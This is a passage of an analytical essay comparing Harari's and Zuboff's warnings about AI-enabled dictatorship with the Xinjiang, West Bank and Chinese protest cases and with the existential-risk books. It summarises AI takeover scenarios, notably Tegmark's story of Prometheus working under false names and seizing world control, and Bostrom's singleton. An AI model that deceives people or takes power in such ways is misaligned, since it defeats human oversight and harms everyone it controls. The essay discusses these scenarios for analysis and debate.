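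China has meanwhile built a rating for companies that is rather like the famous social credit score for individuals. Zumholz (2025), in *Comprehensive Score*, describes how it combines a company's penalties, blacklist entries, and tax and environmental records, region by region. According to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, in April 2026 the State Council released a plan for a unified national system for evaluating companies, and new rules on how companies can get bad records removed came into force.

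The books and the politicians therefore described a system that mostly didn't exist. This probably did some harm by drawing attention away from a place where officials really were grading people for political reasons.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

Administrators in Xinjiang often gave people a score out of 100, according to an Associated Press investigation, Kang's *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (2025). They took points off for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur.

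After riots in 2009 and several deadly attacks in the following years, the Chinese government began mass detentions in Xinjiang in late 2016. It held up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps for political indoctrination. Officials chose many of them with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system supplied by a state-owned military contractor.

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how officials used the app to enter personal details, down to the colour of someone's car and their height in centimetres, to report anything suspicious, and to receive orders to investigate particular people. The platform also gathered records from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries,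 petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones. It used national identity numbers to link all this information to individuals.

The platform then flagged people who did something unusual, such as using a lot of electricity or driving a car registered to somebody else. It also counted 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with avoiding one's own front door or not socialising with the neighbours. A person could be investigated because a relative had a new phone number.

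Much of this required hardly any AI. Human Rights Watch found that a large part of the platform seemed to follow simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver isn't the registered owner, investigate the driver." The researchers couldn't log in or examine the central computers, which may have used more sophisticated methods. But the app suggests that the platform had less information than its reputation implied. When the platform could no longer locate someone, officials could choose a menu option to report that the person had left Xinjiang. This option would have been unnecessary if the platform had been connected to similar police systems in the rest of China.

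The platform also needed an enormous staff. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home and watch them, and some of the officials had to stay with Muslim families. Kang reports that the police also recruited nearly 100,000 officers and opened more than 7,000 outposts. Together, these officials and officers amounted to about one for every 43 of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, or roughly one for every 80 inhabitants. Relative to population, the digital police state of 2017 therefore needed about as many people as the analogue one of 1988, when the Stasi and its informants made up one in 60. The comparison is rough, because the visiting officials took turns and had other duties.

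In one week of June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and held another 706 as criminal suspects, together about two thirds of those flagged.

Another leaked file covers more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Human Rights Watch (2020) found that the platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after four calls from a foreign number that belonged to her sister. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about a tenth of the detentions, but didn't accuse even these people of violence. Most of them were related to someone who had downloaded forbidden material or was already in detention.

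Xinjiang's leaders were willing to accept the false alarms that this list would produce. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who used to work for the regional government, told Kang that they would rather seize thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal. They also set arrest quotas, which made accuracy even less important. One official told Human Rights Watch that, to meet the quotas, he and his colleagues arrested drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them all of extremism.

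The same official said that when the platform lost track of a villager, staff would go to his home and ask whether he had been working in the fields. If he said yes, they filled in the form and left. Officials who were exhausted, or perhaps ashamed, were filling the database with answers they had suggested themselves.

The computers still gave officials names, and an authority that few dared to question. Superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie", although engineers had once rushed to fix a bug so that hundreds of people wrongly marked as high-risk could go free. Checkpoints also made it hard to move around unnoticed. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, set off an alarm at a shopping mall in 2019 when she scanned her identity card and face. Outside her home precinct, she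 usually pretended that she belonged to the Han majority and had left her card behind, but this time she forgot.

Similar systems have since spread. The contractor that built the IJOP won a contract worth nearly $43 million for another in Ningxia, home to many Hui Muslims, according to a document from January 2020. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, found the same surveillance architecture in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. She used more than 300,000 procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026). Such records show what the police bought but not how well it works. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression in Xinjiang amounting to crimes against humanity.

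### The West Bank

Harari's essay came out while the world was still learning about the camps in Xinjiang. His example of the future was the occupied West Bank, where he says Israel has created "a working prototype for a total-surveillance regime". Israel is likely to monitor Palestinians whenever they make a phone call, post on Facebook or travel between cities, and algorithms help its forces find possible threats. He argues that this is why Israel needs surprisingly few soldiers to control about 2.5 million people.

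He describes how, in October 2017, a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer and wrote "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him in case he was planning to run people over. They let him go when they discovered the mistake. *Haaretz*, the Israeli newspaper that reported the arrest, added that police had confirmed no Arabic-speaking officer read the post first. Almost anyone who knew the language could have prevented the arrest, so the story is better evidence of how carelessly the police used surveillance than of how powerful it is.

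The system became more thorough after Harari wrote. In November 2021 the *Washington Post* described Blue Wolf, a phone app that soldiers used to photograph Palestinians and match their faces to a database. The app showed a colour indicating whether to detain the person or let them pass. Units competed to take the most photographs, for prizes such as a night off. In 2023 Amnesty International reported on Red Wolf, which scans faces at checkpoints in Hebron. Soldiers can turn back anyone it doesn't recognise, even people on their way home.

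In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud computers in Europe since 2022. By July 2025 the unit had about 11,500 terabytes of data there, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio, or around 40 hours for every Palestinian in the West Bank and Gaza. A person listening full-time would need about 100,000 years to hear it all, so only software could search it. Some of the reporters' sources said that the unit used the recordings to choose targets for air strikes in Gaza and to find grounds for blackmail or arrest in the West Bank.

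Microsoft's review found evidence to support parts of the story, and in September 2025 it cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. An American company could withdraw a tool from a foreign army, which gives some support to Harari's later worry about who controls a ruler's machines. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had found out, and it couldn't make the army delete the data.

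All this fits Harari's description of monitoring, but his claim about soldiers fits events less well. In January 2025 Israel began a large operation in the northern West Bank. It sent in tanks for the first time in more than twenty years and drove about 40,000 people from refugee camps. Gaza fits his theory even less well. Israel watched the territory with cameras, sensors and wiretaps, and officers had obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack more than a year in advance, as the *New York Times* reported, but dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies broke through the fence and killed about 1,200 people.

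The West Bank is also an awkward example for an essay about technology and tyranny, because Israel holds competitive elections, though Palestinians in the West Bank can't vote in them. A government can be democratic towards its own citizens and still subject another population to surveillance that those citizens wouldn't accept for themselves.

### Measuring the effect on protest

The police in all of these places also had guns and prisons, so it is hard to tell how much the technology itself achieved. The best attempt to measure this is *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja and colleagues combined three sets of Chinese records. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by the police and other security agencies. They also counted the new software that 7,837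 facial-recognition companies had registered with the government.

The police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area the size of a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the AI worked. Because places with more unrest buy more AI, a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest.

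The researchers used the weather to get around this. Police purchases don't cause thunderstorms, but some kinds of weather make protest more or less likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. A statistical procedure chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations. The researchers could then ask whether favourable conditions led to less unrest where the police already owned more AI. Leaving out a few smaller terms, their basic result is:

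unrest due to conditions = (0.92 − 0.23 × A) × W

W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is how much AI the police have already bought, both in standard deviations from the average. If the police own an average amount of AI, a one-unit rise in W adds 0.92 standard deviations of unrest. If they own one standard deviation more, it adds 0.69, a quarter less. When the researchers counted AI and high-resolution cameras together, the effect of the weather fell by about half, but cameras alone made no difference to it.

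Cities with more police AI might simply be better run, so the researchers also looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. These hiring results are some of the best support for Harari's idea that machines can reduce a regime's need for people. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the police bought technology and recruited officers at the same time.

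The result is believable but not very precise. In the basic version, the margin of error allows for a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Police forces didn't get AI at random, so some unmeasured difference between the cities could explain part of the result. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests and the rest were demands and threats, though the pattern was similar for each kind. The database also counts only unrest that reached the news. The researchers argue that China doesn't usually censor such reports and that another source gave similar numbers, but police who stop a protest early may also keep it from being reported. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

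The companies gained too. In the two years after its first security contract in a restive prefecture, a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Roughly half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract in a similar place came from another part of the government. That difference is large because only about 1 percent of them exported at all. Police contracts bring money and many labelled faces. But a count of registered products doesn't measure their quality, and the study can't establish whether other kinds of AI lost out.

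### The protests of 2022

The study's data on unrest end in 2020. Two years later China had its most widespread political protests since 1989. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people. Parts of the city had been under lockdown for more than a hundred days, and many people believed that lockdown barriers had kept residents from escaping. Crowds gathered in Urumqi the next day, then in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities. In Shanghai some protesters shouted for Xi Jinping to resign.

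These were among the most closely watched cities on earth, and the health codes had made it easier than ever to follow people's movements. Yet the police didn't see the protests coming, or at least didn't prevent them. The formula in *AI-tocracy* helps to explain how surveillance can reduce protest without preventing it. In a place with two standard deviations more police AI than average, conditions have about half their usual effect on unrest. If anger doubles, as it may well have done after long lockdowns, such a place will have as much unrest as an average place had before. The 2022 protests are therefore good evidence against total control, but they don't refute the claim that surveillance makes protest less common, because nobody knows how many more people would have come out in cities without cameras.

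Most of the people in the videos of the Urumqi crowd appeared to be Han Chinese. A Uyghur woman in the city told the Associated Press that Uyghurs were angry too, but were too frightened to go into the streets. The same cameras covered both groups, so they probably acted differently because they expected different treatment from the police.

Surveillance was more useful to the police after the protests. The *New York Times* reported that officers in several cities used phone location data and facial recognition to trace people who had attended. Some protesters who had covered their faces still got a call from the police. Cao Zhixin, an editor at a Beijing publishing house, recorded a video asking people not to let her and her friends disappear without explanation. The police held her for about four months. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by then, but no lasting movement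 came out of the protests.

### Policing a country and running one

The pandemic also tested Harari's larger claim that centralised data might help a dictatorship govern better. For two years, China's results seemed to support the claim. Officials used the health codes, along with mass testing and closed borders, to find infections and isolate people, and far fewer died than in the United States or Britain. But democracies such as New Zealand also kept deaths low for most of that time, without surveillance on China's scale.

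Then the highly contagious Omicron variant made the old policy much harder to sustain. The government knew how many elderly people still lacked a booster dose, and it could have spent 2022 vaccinating them and preparing hospitals. Instead it put much of its effort into further lockdowns and then ended most controls within days, at the start of winter. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that there were about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the following two months. The estimate is uncertain, partly because it extrapolates from obituaries at a few universities and from internet searches. The government's main failure was its choice of policy, which more data on where people had been wouldn't have corrected.

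*AI-tocracy* supports Harari slightly more on prosperity. Martin Beraja, one of its authors, told MIT News, in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, that autocratic institutions may develop alongside growth when the same technologies serve both. He added that the study doesn't contradict earlier research, which found that democratic institutions produce more growth over time. The study covers only face recognition, an unusual industry because its biggest customer wanted to identify people in crowds. Government spending on that technology doesn't produce better vaccines or fairer courts.

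The officials in Xinjiang had little need for accurate predictions either. They had quotas to fill, and crude software backed by a large police force was enough to fill them. A list of 24,412 names was useful to them whether or not anyone on it was dangerous.

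## What the existential-risk books said about data and tyranny

Crude software was enough for the officials in Xinjiang. The existential-risk books are mostly about far cleverer machines, but all four also discuss surveillance or dictatorship. That doesn't mean they engage with Harari or Zuboff, because a writer can describe a surveillance state without having read either, or cite one in a note without assessing the argument. Answering Harari would mean giving a reason to accept or reject one of his premises, such as the claim that a government with everyone's data in one place can outperform its rivals.

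### Rulers with a superintelligence

Bostrom couldn't have answered the bestsellers, because *Superintelligence* came out two years before the English edition of *Homo Deus* and four years before Zuboff's book. He does write about political domination. He argues that one AI project may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it take over the world. The result could be what he calls a singleton, a single authority that no rival can challenge. Bostrom uses the word neutrally, so a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI that rules by itself.

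Bostrom also anticipated part of Harari's worry about useless people. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did their work more cheaply. Bostrom asks what would happen to human workers if machines could likewise do their jobs for less than it costs to keep a person alive. His answer is mainly about income. People who own capital could live very well, and everyone else would need help from them or from the state. Harari adds that people without economic value may lose their political power too.

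Tegmark (2017) gave a surveillance state much more space. *Life 3.0* begins with a story, excerpted in the magazine Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. On a Friday morning the Omegas start up Prometheus, an AI that is good at designing better AI. By two in the afternoon it has reached its fifth version and far surpassed its makers. It first earns money by doing small online jobs under false names, doubling the team's investment every eight hours until the work runs out at about a million dollars a day. Then it makes animated films, which the Omegas sell through a media company with invented suppliers. Later they use their media to win people over to their politics, and they eventually run the world.

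The Omegas win in this story because nobody else has Prometheus. Data matter too. Prometheus learns from a copy of much of the web, including much of Facebook, and works out from it what different groups of customers like. But other companies also have plenty of such data.

They also mean well, but in a later section called "Totalitarianism", Tegmark asks what could happen if the people in charge didn't. He imagines a government that makes everyone wear a security bracelet, which uploads their location, their health and the conversations around them. It can punish the wearer with pain or paralysis, and inject a poison if they try to take it off. He points out that human police might refuse an order to kill everybody in some group, but this system would carry it out. He thinks such a state would be practically impossible to overthrow.

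Harari published his story about the North Korean bracelet a year later. His bracelet is meant to detect anger, while Tegmark's mainly enforces rules. But Tegmark had already combined total surveillance with machines that never refuse orders, and had drawn the conclusion that Harari's essay only suggests. Tegmark's dictator also starts with a superintelligence that nobody can match, so it doesn't matter whether ordinary AI and a large database would have given him an edge.

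*Life 3.0* also describes twelve possible futures over the next 10,000 years. In one of them, called "1984", humans run a permanent surveillance state that bans the research needed to build a superintelligence. The state exists partly to limit AI, which almost reverses Harari's fear of a dictatorship that AI helps to create.

Tegmark quotes Harari's *Homo Deus* in his chapter on consciousness, but the passage is not about data or dictatorship. In it, Harari challenges scientists to explain why torture is wrong without mentioning feelings, if they think feelings are irrelevant.

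### Russell's automated Stasi

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) comes closer to the bestsellers' subject. Its chapter on misuses of AI opens with several pages on surveillance and control. Russell writes that in a regime that adopts the technology, it will be as if every citizen had a personal Stasi officer watching around the clock.

Russell then describes ways to change people's behavior. The crudest is automated blackmail. A program finds something its victim shouldn't be doing, sends a threat and learns from how much money the victim sends back. Early in 2015 he suggested to a computer security expert that such systems might soon be possible, and the expert laughed and told him they already existed. A government could use the same program to get obedience instead of money.

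A subtler method is to choose what people read. An AI can track someone's habits, tailor a message to them, measure how long they spend on it and adjust the next one. Russell also describes faked videos and large numbers of false accounts. In the last and most direct method, a state watches everyone's behaviour and hands out rewards and punishments.

Russell comes closest to Zuboff in his first chapter, where he discusses the algorithms that choose posts on social media. These algorithms are designed to get clicks. They can get more by showing people what they already like, or by changing people so that they are easier to predict. He thinks that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so an algorithm can get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

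Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate user sees 100 articles a week and clicks on 10. If the algorithm shows her angrier articles for four weeks, she clicks on only 8 a week, so the algorithm loses 8 clicks in total. But if she has become more partisan by then and clicks on 15 a week, it makes up the loss in the second week and gains from then on. A program that judged each article only by whether she clicked on it at once would count those four weeks as a loss. Russell acknowledges in an endnote that simple systems may not have this effect, but says it should appear in systems that learn from a user's whole history.

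Zuboff also thinks that companies change people's behaviour to make it predictable, but she says they do it because their customers will pay for certainty. Russell thinks a company may do it unintentionally, by giving a learning system a badly chosen goal. Zuboff would abolish the business, whereas an engineer who agrees with Russell might start by changing the goal.

Russell blames the effect for a great deal, including the resurgence of fascism, but offers little evidence that it is large. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order for three months around the 2020 American election. The researchers found no significant change in these users' political attitudes. Three months may be too short, and the users had been on the platforms for years, but the result makes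 Russell's description of the damage look too confident.

Russell cites Zuboff in only one of his more than 350 endnotes. That note lists *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Roger McNamee's *Zucked*, a critical book about Facebook, as recent books on surveillance and control. Harari appears in neither the endnotes nor the index of the page proofs. The same index has eight page references for Bostrom and three for Tegmark, and Russell thanks both Tegmark and Ord for reading drafts.

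The endnote doesn't discuss Zuboff's theory, but in the main text Russell makes an argument relevant to Harari's. He imagines officials who think everyone would be better off if people behaved well and worked for the country's progress, so they set up a system to measure and reward good conduct. Russell objects that constant monitoring would make people miserable, even if society looked harmonious. He adds that visiting a sick friend would stop being an act of kindness if it earned points, and that a single scale of virtue would ignore the many ways people contribute to a society.

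He then cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people have a reason to aim at it. His example is an American university ranking that judged the quality of teaching staff by their salaries. Universities raised salaries to climb the ranking, and the students who paid for this didn't necessarily get better teaching.

The same thing could happen in a town like Rongcheng, where residents could earn points by volunteering. Suppose 100 people volunteer before the scheme starts, and 90 of them do it because they care about their neighbours. The scheme then attracts another 900 who want only the points. The share of volunteers who care falls from 90 percent to 9 percent, so a list of volunteers is no longer a good guide to who is public-spirited.

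This is close to the objection that Farrell, Newman and Wallace raised in *Spirals of Delusion*, that officials doctor any statistic that decides their promotion. Russell therefore partly answers Harari without naming him. But people can't easily fake a brain scan to earn points, so his argument does little against Harari's medical example. A ruler who wants only outward obedience may also be content with 1,000 volunteers, whatever their motives. And in these pages Russell asks whether the scheme would be good for people, not whether a state with more data would overtake a freer one.

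### Ord's permanent dystopia

*The Precipice* formally includes dictatorship among the existential risks. Ord counts extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

On this definition, permanence matters as much as cruelty. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years and killed millions of people, but it ended, so it wasn't an existential catastrophe. A milder regime that nobody could ever remove might be one if it ruled the whole world and made life nearly worthless.

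Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everybody else. In an undesired one, people drift into a world that hardly anybody wants, for instance through competition. In a desired one, most people have come to want something that ruins their future. Harari's digital dictatorship would be an enforced dystopia if it became permanent. Zuboff's surveillance capitalism would fit the undesired kind better, though she thinks democracies can still get out of it.

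Of the four authors, Ord comes nearest to asking whether technology favours tyranny. He takes Hitler and Stalin as proof that a state can control an enormous population, but doubts that either had the means to make his rule last. He thinks this may change, because AI could monitor everything that happens in public places and online. He also says that the internet and encrypted messages help people who resist, and he doesn't claim to know which side will gain more.

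But he is asking whether a tyranny could survive, whereas Harari argues that one could outperform other countries. The two issues are related because if dictatorships ran their economies better, free countries might become too weak to shelter exiles, broadcast news or show people that life could be different. A regime could then last longer even if its police got no better.

| Book | What it covers | Closest contact with the bestsellers' arguments |
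|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | One AI project takes over the world, possibly as a tyranny | Cheap machines leave human workers without a living |
| *Life 3.0* | A police state with a superintelligence, and one that bans it | Machines carry out orders that human police might refuse |
| *Human Compatible* | Automated surveillance, blackmail, tailored messages, state rewards | Algorithms make users more predictable, and rewards spoil the measures they depend on |
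| *The Precipice* | A permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe | AI monitoring may make regimes last longer |

### The computer that calculates pi

Harari knew the existential-risk argument before he wrote about digital dictatorships. In *Homo Deus* he retells what he calls a popular scenario, in which a company builds the first superintelligence and gives it a harmless test, such as calculating pi, whose digits never end. Before anyone notices, the machine takes over the planet, kills all humans, conquers the galaxy and turns the known universe into a giant computer that calculates pi for billions of years.

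Bostrom had used the same goal in *Superintelligence*, along with counting grains of sand and making paperclips, to show that a very intelligent machine could pursue something pointless. Harari rightly warns that even goals that seem benign might backfire horribly.

The machine in this story needs no consciousness and does exactly what its makers told it to. Harari had therefore already published an answer to his later claim that AI would probably always obey.

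A reader of *Homo Deus* might not have noticed the problem, because Harari says little about how such machines work. Meyer (2025), in *The Rhetoric of Non-Knowledge in Popularizations of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that Harari avoids any detailed discussion of machine learning, while Tegmark spends several pages of *Life 3.0* on neural networks. Meyer thinks Harari covers the gap with analogies and religious language. For instance, Harari calls the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* a book of prophecies and says its title echoes the Bible.

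Meyer also thinks that *Homo Deus* presents the apocalypse as inevitable. This seems too strong, since Harari says near the end that his scenarios are possibilities rather than prophecies. But Meyer's complaint about mechanisms is fair. Someone who knows how a program learns from rewards can see why it might pursue the wrong goal, and without that explanation the universe-sized computer sounds like a fairy tale.

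In an article for UnHerd, the journalist James Bloodworth (2018) called the argument behind *Life 3.0* similar in many ways to that of *Homo Deus*. Both books warn that humans may hand control to something more capable. But in Tegmark's worst cases the machine takes control because it is cleverer than we are, whereas Harari expects people to give up decisions one at a time to a system that knows them well.

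Zuboff gives machines a smaller role. She treats machine intelligence as surveillance capitalism's means of production, as a steam engine was for a cotton mill, and insists that surveillance capitalism is not a technology. If a machine does harm, she asks which company deployed it and how that company makes money. Bostrom or Russell could object that an owner may choose a machine's goal without controlling how the machine reaches it. The social media algorithms in *Human Compatible* would be a good case for them to argue about, because the companies chose clicks as the goal.

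### Harari's review of *Life 3.0*

Harari reviewed *Life 3.0* for the *Guardian* in 2017, and *Gulf News* also ran the review under a gloomier headline, "We are ignoring the AI apocalypse". The review is mostly friendly, and Harari praises Tegmark for explaining that the danger lies in competent machines with the wrong goals, not in evil robots.

Harari's main criticism is that Tegmark pays too little attention to the combination of AI and biotechnology. Harari argues that "rather crude and dumb AI" will be good enough to hack humans, predict their feelings and manipulate their desires long before superintelligence exists. He says this will make elections and free markets obsolete, and suggests that the end might come as "apocalypse by shopping".

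This criticism is strongest on the order of events. If weaker AI changes politics first, the society that eventually builds a superintelligence may differ from the one Tegmark's readers live in. The assumption that crude AI can hack people is the weakest part of the argument. Persuasion experiments since then have found modest effects that mostly fade, and the largest came from capable language models rather than crude programs.

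Harari also reminds readers that a surveillance system could destroy democracy without any killer machines. His review doesn't mention the parts of *Life 3.0* closest to his own interests, which are Tegmark's section on totalitarianism and a scenario named after Orwell's novel.

He also doubts that readers will think, as Tegmark does, on the scale of galaxies and millions of years. Political systems barely manage to plan for decades, he writes, and people have Trump and Brexit to deal with. He may well be right about readers, but that doesn't show that Tegmark is wrong about the risk.

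### An hour with Tegmark

On the last day of 2019, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an hour-long podcast conversation between the two men, *On Consciousness, Morality, Effective Altruism & Myth* (2019). They agreed on much, including factory farming and the neglected danger of nuclear war.

Tegmark and Harari disagreed about existential risk. Tegmark said he hadn't seen Harari write as much about it, and asked how he weighed the billions of future lives that extinction would prevent. Harari replied that experiences probably can't be added up. If eating an ice cream were worth one point and a murder minus a million, he said, killing someone would be justified whenever it let 1,000,001 people enjoy an ice cream.

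Harari also worried that warning the public about too many possible apocalypses would make people lose hope, and he wanted experts to concentrate on the most likely ones. Tegmark answered that the size of the damage matters too. If nuclear war has a 1 percent chance each year and could kill 7 billion people, that averages 70 million deaths a year. Harari agreed.

But when they turned to AI a few minutes later, he went back to comparing likelihoods. He put the chance of general AI within 30 years at "very, very small" and the chance that primitive AI would completely disrupt the economy and politics at about 100 percent. He said that talk of paperclips distracts people from the AI arms race. Tegmark mentioned a survey in which most AI researchers expected general AI within decades.

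Harari's estimate now looks too long. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A more cautious expert panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gave a median date of 2050, only about thirty years after the conversation, for AI that beats most professionals at desk work, assuming it comes this century.

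Tegmark's rule would have mattered even if Harari had been right about the odds. With 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, a 1 percent chance that a superintelligence kills everyone within 30 years would mean 77 million expected deaths. To put digital dictatorship first, Harari would have needed to say how much harm it would do, as well as how likely it was. His point about ice cream doesn't remove the difficulty, because counting deaths doesn't require adding up pleasures.

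They spent much longer on hacking and monitoring, about fifteen minutes, and here they mostly agreed. Tegmark had already said he didn't want AI to create "1984 on steroids". Harari proposed using the same technology to serve citizens, for example with an app that shows which relatives a politician has appointed to government jobs, or an "antivirus for the mind" that warns people when somebody is trying to manipulate them. Tegmark said his institute was interested in supporting such tools.

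Neither Harari nor Tegmark brought up Harari's claim, published only the year before, that AI might make dictatorships more efficient than democracies. Some of Harari's remarks even seem to conflict with it. He told Tegmark that the new technology isn't inherently anti-democratic, and that there was no real technological difference between the Soviet Union and the United States, only different decisions about how to use the same tools. In the *Atlantic* essay, he had argued that the technology of the time helped the Americans win because nobody could process all the information in one place.

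Both statements can be true, since people may be free to build either kind of society with the same computers even if one kind works better. Which kind works better would then matter a great deal, and Tegmark had his own reason to ask, because he feared what a ruler with a superintelligence might do. If Harari was right that concentrated data would put dictatorships ahead, a dictator would also have a better chance of getting a superintelligence first.

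## Why the existential-risk books engaged so little

Tegmark had a reason to press Harari about dictatorships, and Russell and Ord had similar reasons. Authors seldom explain why they leave something out, so any account of their silence is partly guesswork. The table lists seven explanations, what each predicts, and how much each relies on the authors' own words.

| Explanation | Prediction | Basis |
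|---|---|---|
| Dates | Later books engage more than earlier ones | Publication dates |
| Permanence | The authors care about tyranny only where it might never end | Their own words |
| Agent or tool | They write more about machines that escape control than about rulers who keep it | Their own words |
| Division of labour | They mention surveillance and then leave it to others | Partly their own words |
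| Surveillance as protection | They hesitate to condemn surveillance | Inference from two papers |
| Doubts about rigour | They pass over popular books and cite better research | Inference |
| Funding and ideology | They go easy on technology companies and ignore outsiders | Critics' charge |

### Dates

*Superintelligence* came out before all of these works, so Bostrom could not have responded to them. Tegmark could have responded to *Homo Deus*, which appeared before *Life 3.0*, but not to Harari's *Atlantic* essay or Zuboff's book, which came out more than a year after it.

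The page proofs of *Human Compatible* carry a typesetter's stamp dated 7 August 2019, about ten months after Harari's essay and seven months after the English edition of Zuboff's book. Russell's case is harder because he had time to add Zuboff to an endnote, as he did, but perhaps not to rethink a chapter. Ord had a few more months.

Publication dates explain why the early existential-risk books engaged so little with the bestsellers, but they don't explain much else. Russell had had three years to read the bestsellers when he wrote a later essay, *If We Succeed*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes on his blog. Russell lists "cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation, and political manipulation" among the misuses of existing AI, but says his concern in the essay is different. He then repeats the main proposal of his book.

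### Tyranny that never ends

In *The Precipice*, Ord counts a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and Harari's essay argued only that dictatorships might overtake democracies. A reader who applied this definition strictly could therefore decide that the essay was not about existential risk.

But people who studied existential risk had been writing about permanent tyranny for years. Bostrom and Cirkovic commissioned a chapter, "The totalitarian threat", from the economist Bryan Caplan for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan had posted a summary on his blog, Econlib, in 2005. He asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended because such regimes must end, or only by luck.

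Caplan thinks it was mostly luck that twentieth-century totalitarianism did not last. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Both communist regimes were most secure while they were starving millions of people. They softened later because new leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth. Those leaders had lost faith partly because high officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

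A regime can protect its officials' faith by closing the borders, as Albania did. But the country then stops learning from others, falls behind and may become weak enough for a neighbour to conquer. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian world government would escape it, because there would be no richer country to envy and no rival to fall behind.

He also worries about technology that would solve the succession problem. A regime could use brain scans to keep secret doubters out of the party, genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically, or medicine to keep the dictator alive. He worries much less about surveillance. He grants that it would help root out dissent but doubts it would make a regime last longer, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid after Stalin.

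Someone who had read Caplan might therefore have been unworried by what Harari wrote about surveillance cameras. But Harari's claim about efficiency should have caught their attention, because it would remove, if true, the weakness Caplan relied on. If centralised data made dictatorships as rich as democracies, their officials could travel abroad and find nothing to envy. A regime could then keep its borders open without losing the loyalty of its future leaders.

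Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and at 25 percent if it fell to one. If those were the only two cases, his estimates would imply that the probability of world government, q, is about one in five (0.05 = 0.25q + 0.001(1 − q)).

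Spread evenly over ten centuries, a 5 percent chance is about half a percent per century. Ord puts the chance of a catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten, about twenty times as high. A writer who accepted both figures could therefore take permanent tyranny seriously and still give it a short section. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the effective altruism movement, reasons this way. Its overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, says the only reason not to rank the problem among the very worst is that it seems less likely than some others.

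The political scientist Allan Dafoe ranked it higher. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research programme for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. It lists "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders. Dafoe published this version in August 2018, weeks before Harari's essay.

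These writers' focus on permanence therefore explains why they passed over ordinary surveillance, such as insurers buying driving records, but not why they neglected an argument about how dictatorships might come to outlast their rivals, a question their own colleagues had raised.

### Fear of disobedience and fear of obedience

In the preface to *Human Compatible*, Russell says his book is about the problem of control, by which he means "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". The word "us" leaves out Harari and Zuboff's question of who among us would have that power.

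The existential-risk books emphasize alignment because it seems more urgent than misuse by a dictator. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a dictator who builds one cannot control it either. He can misuse it only after somebody has solved alignment.

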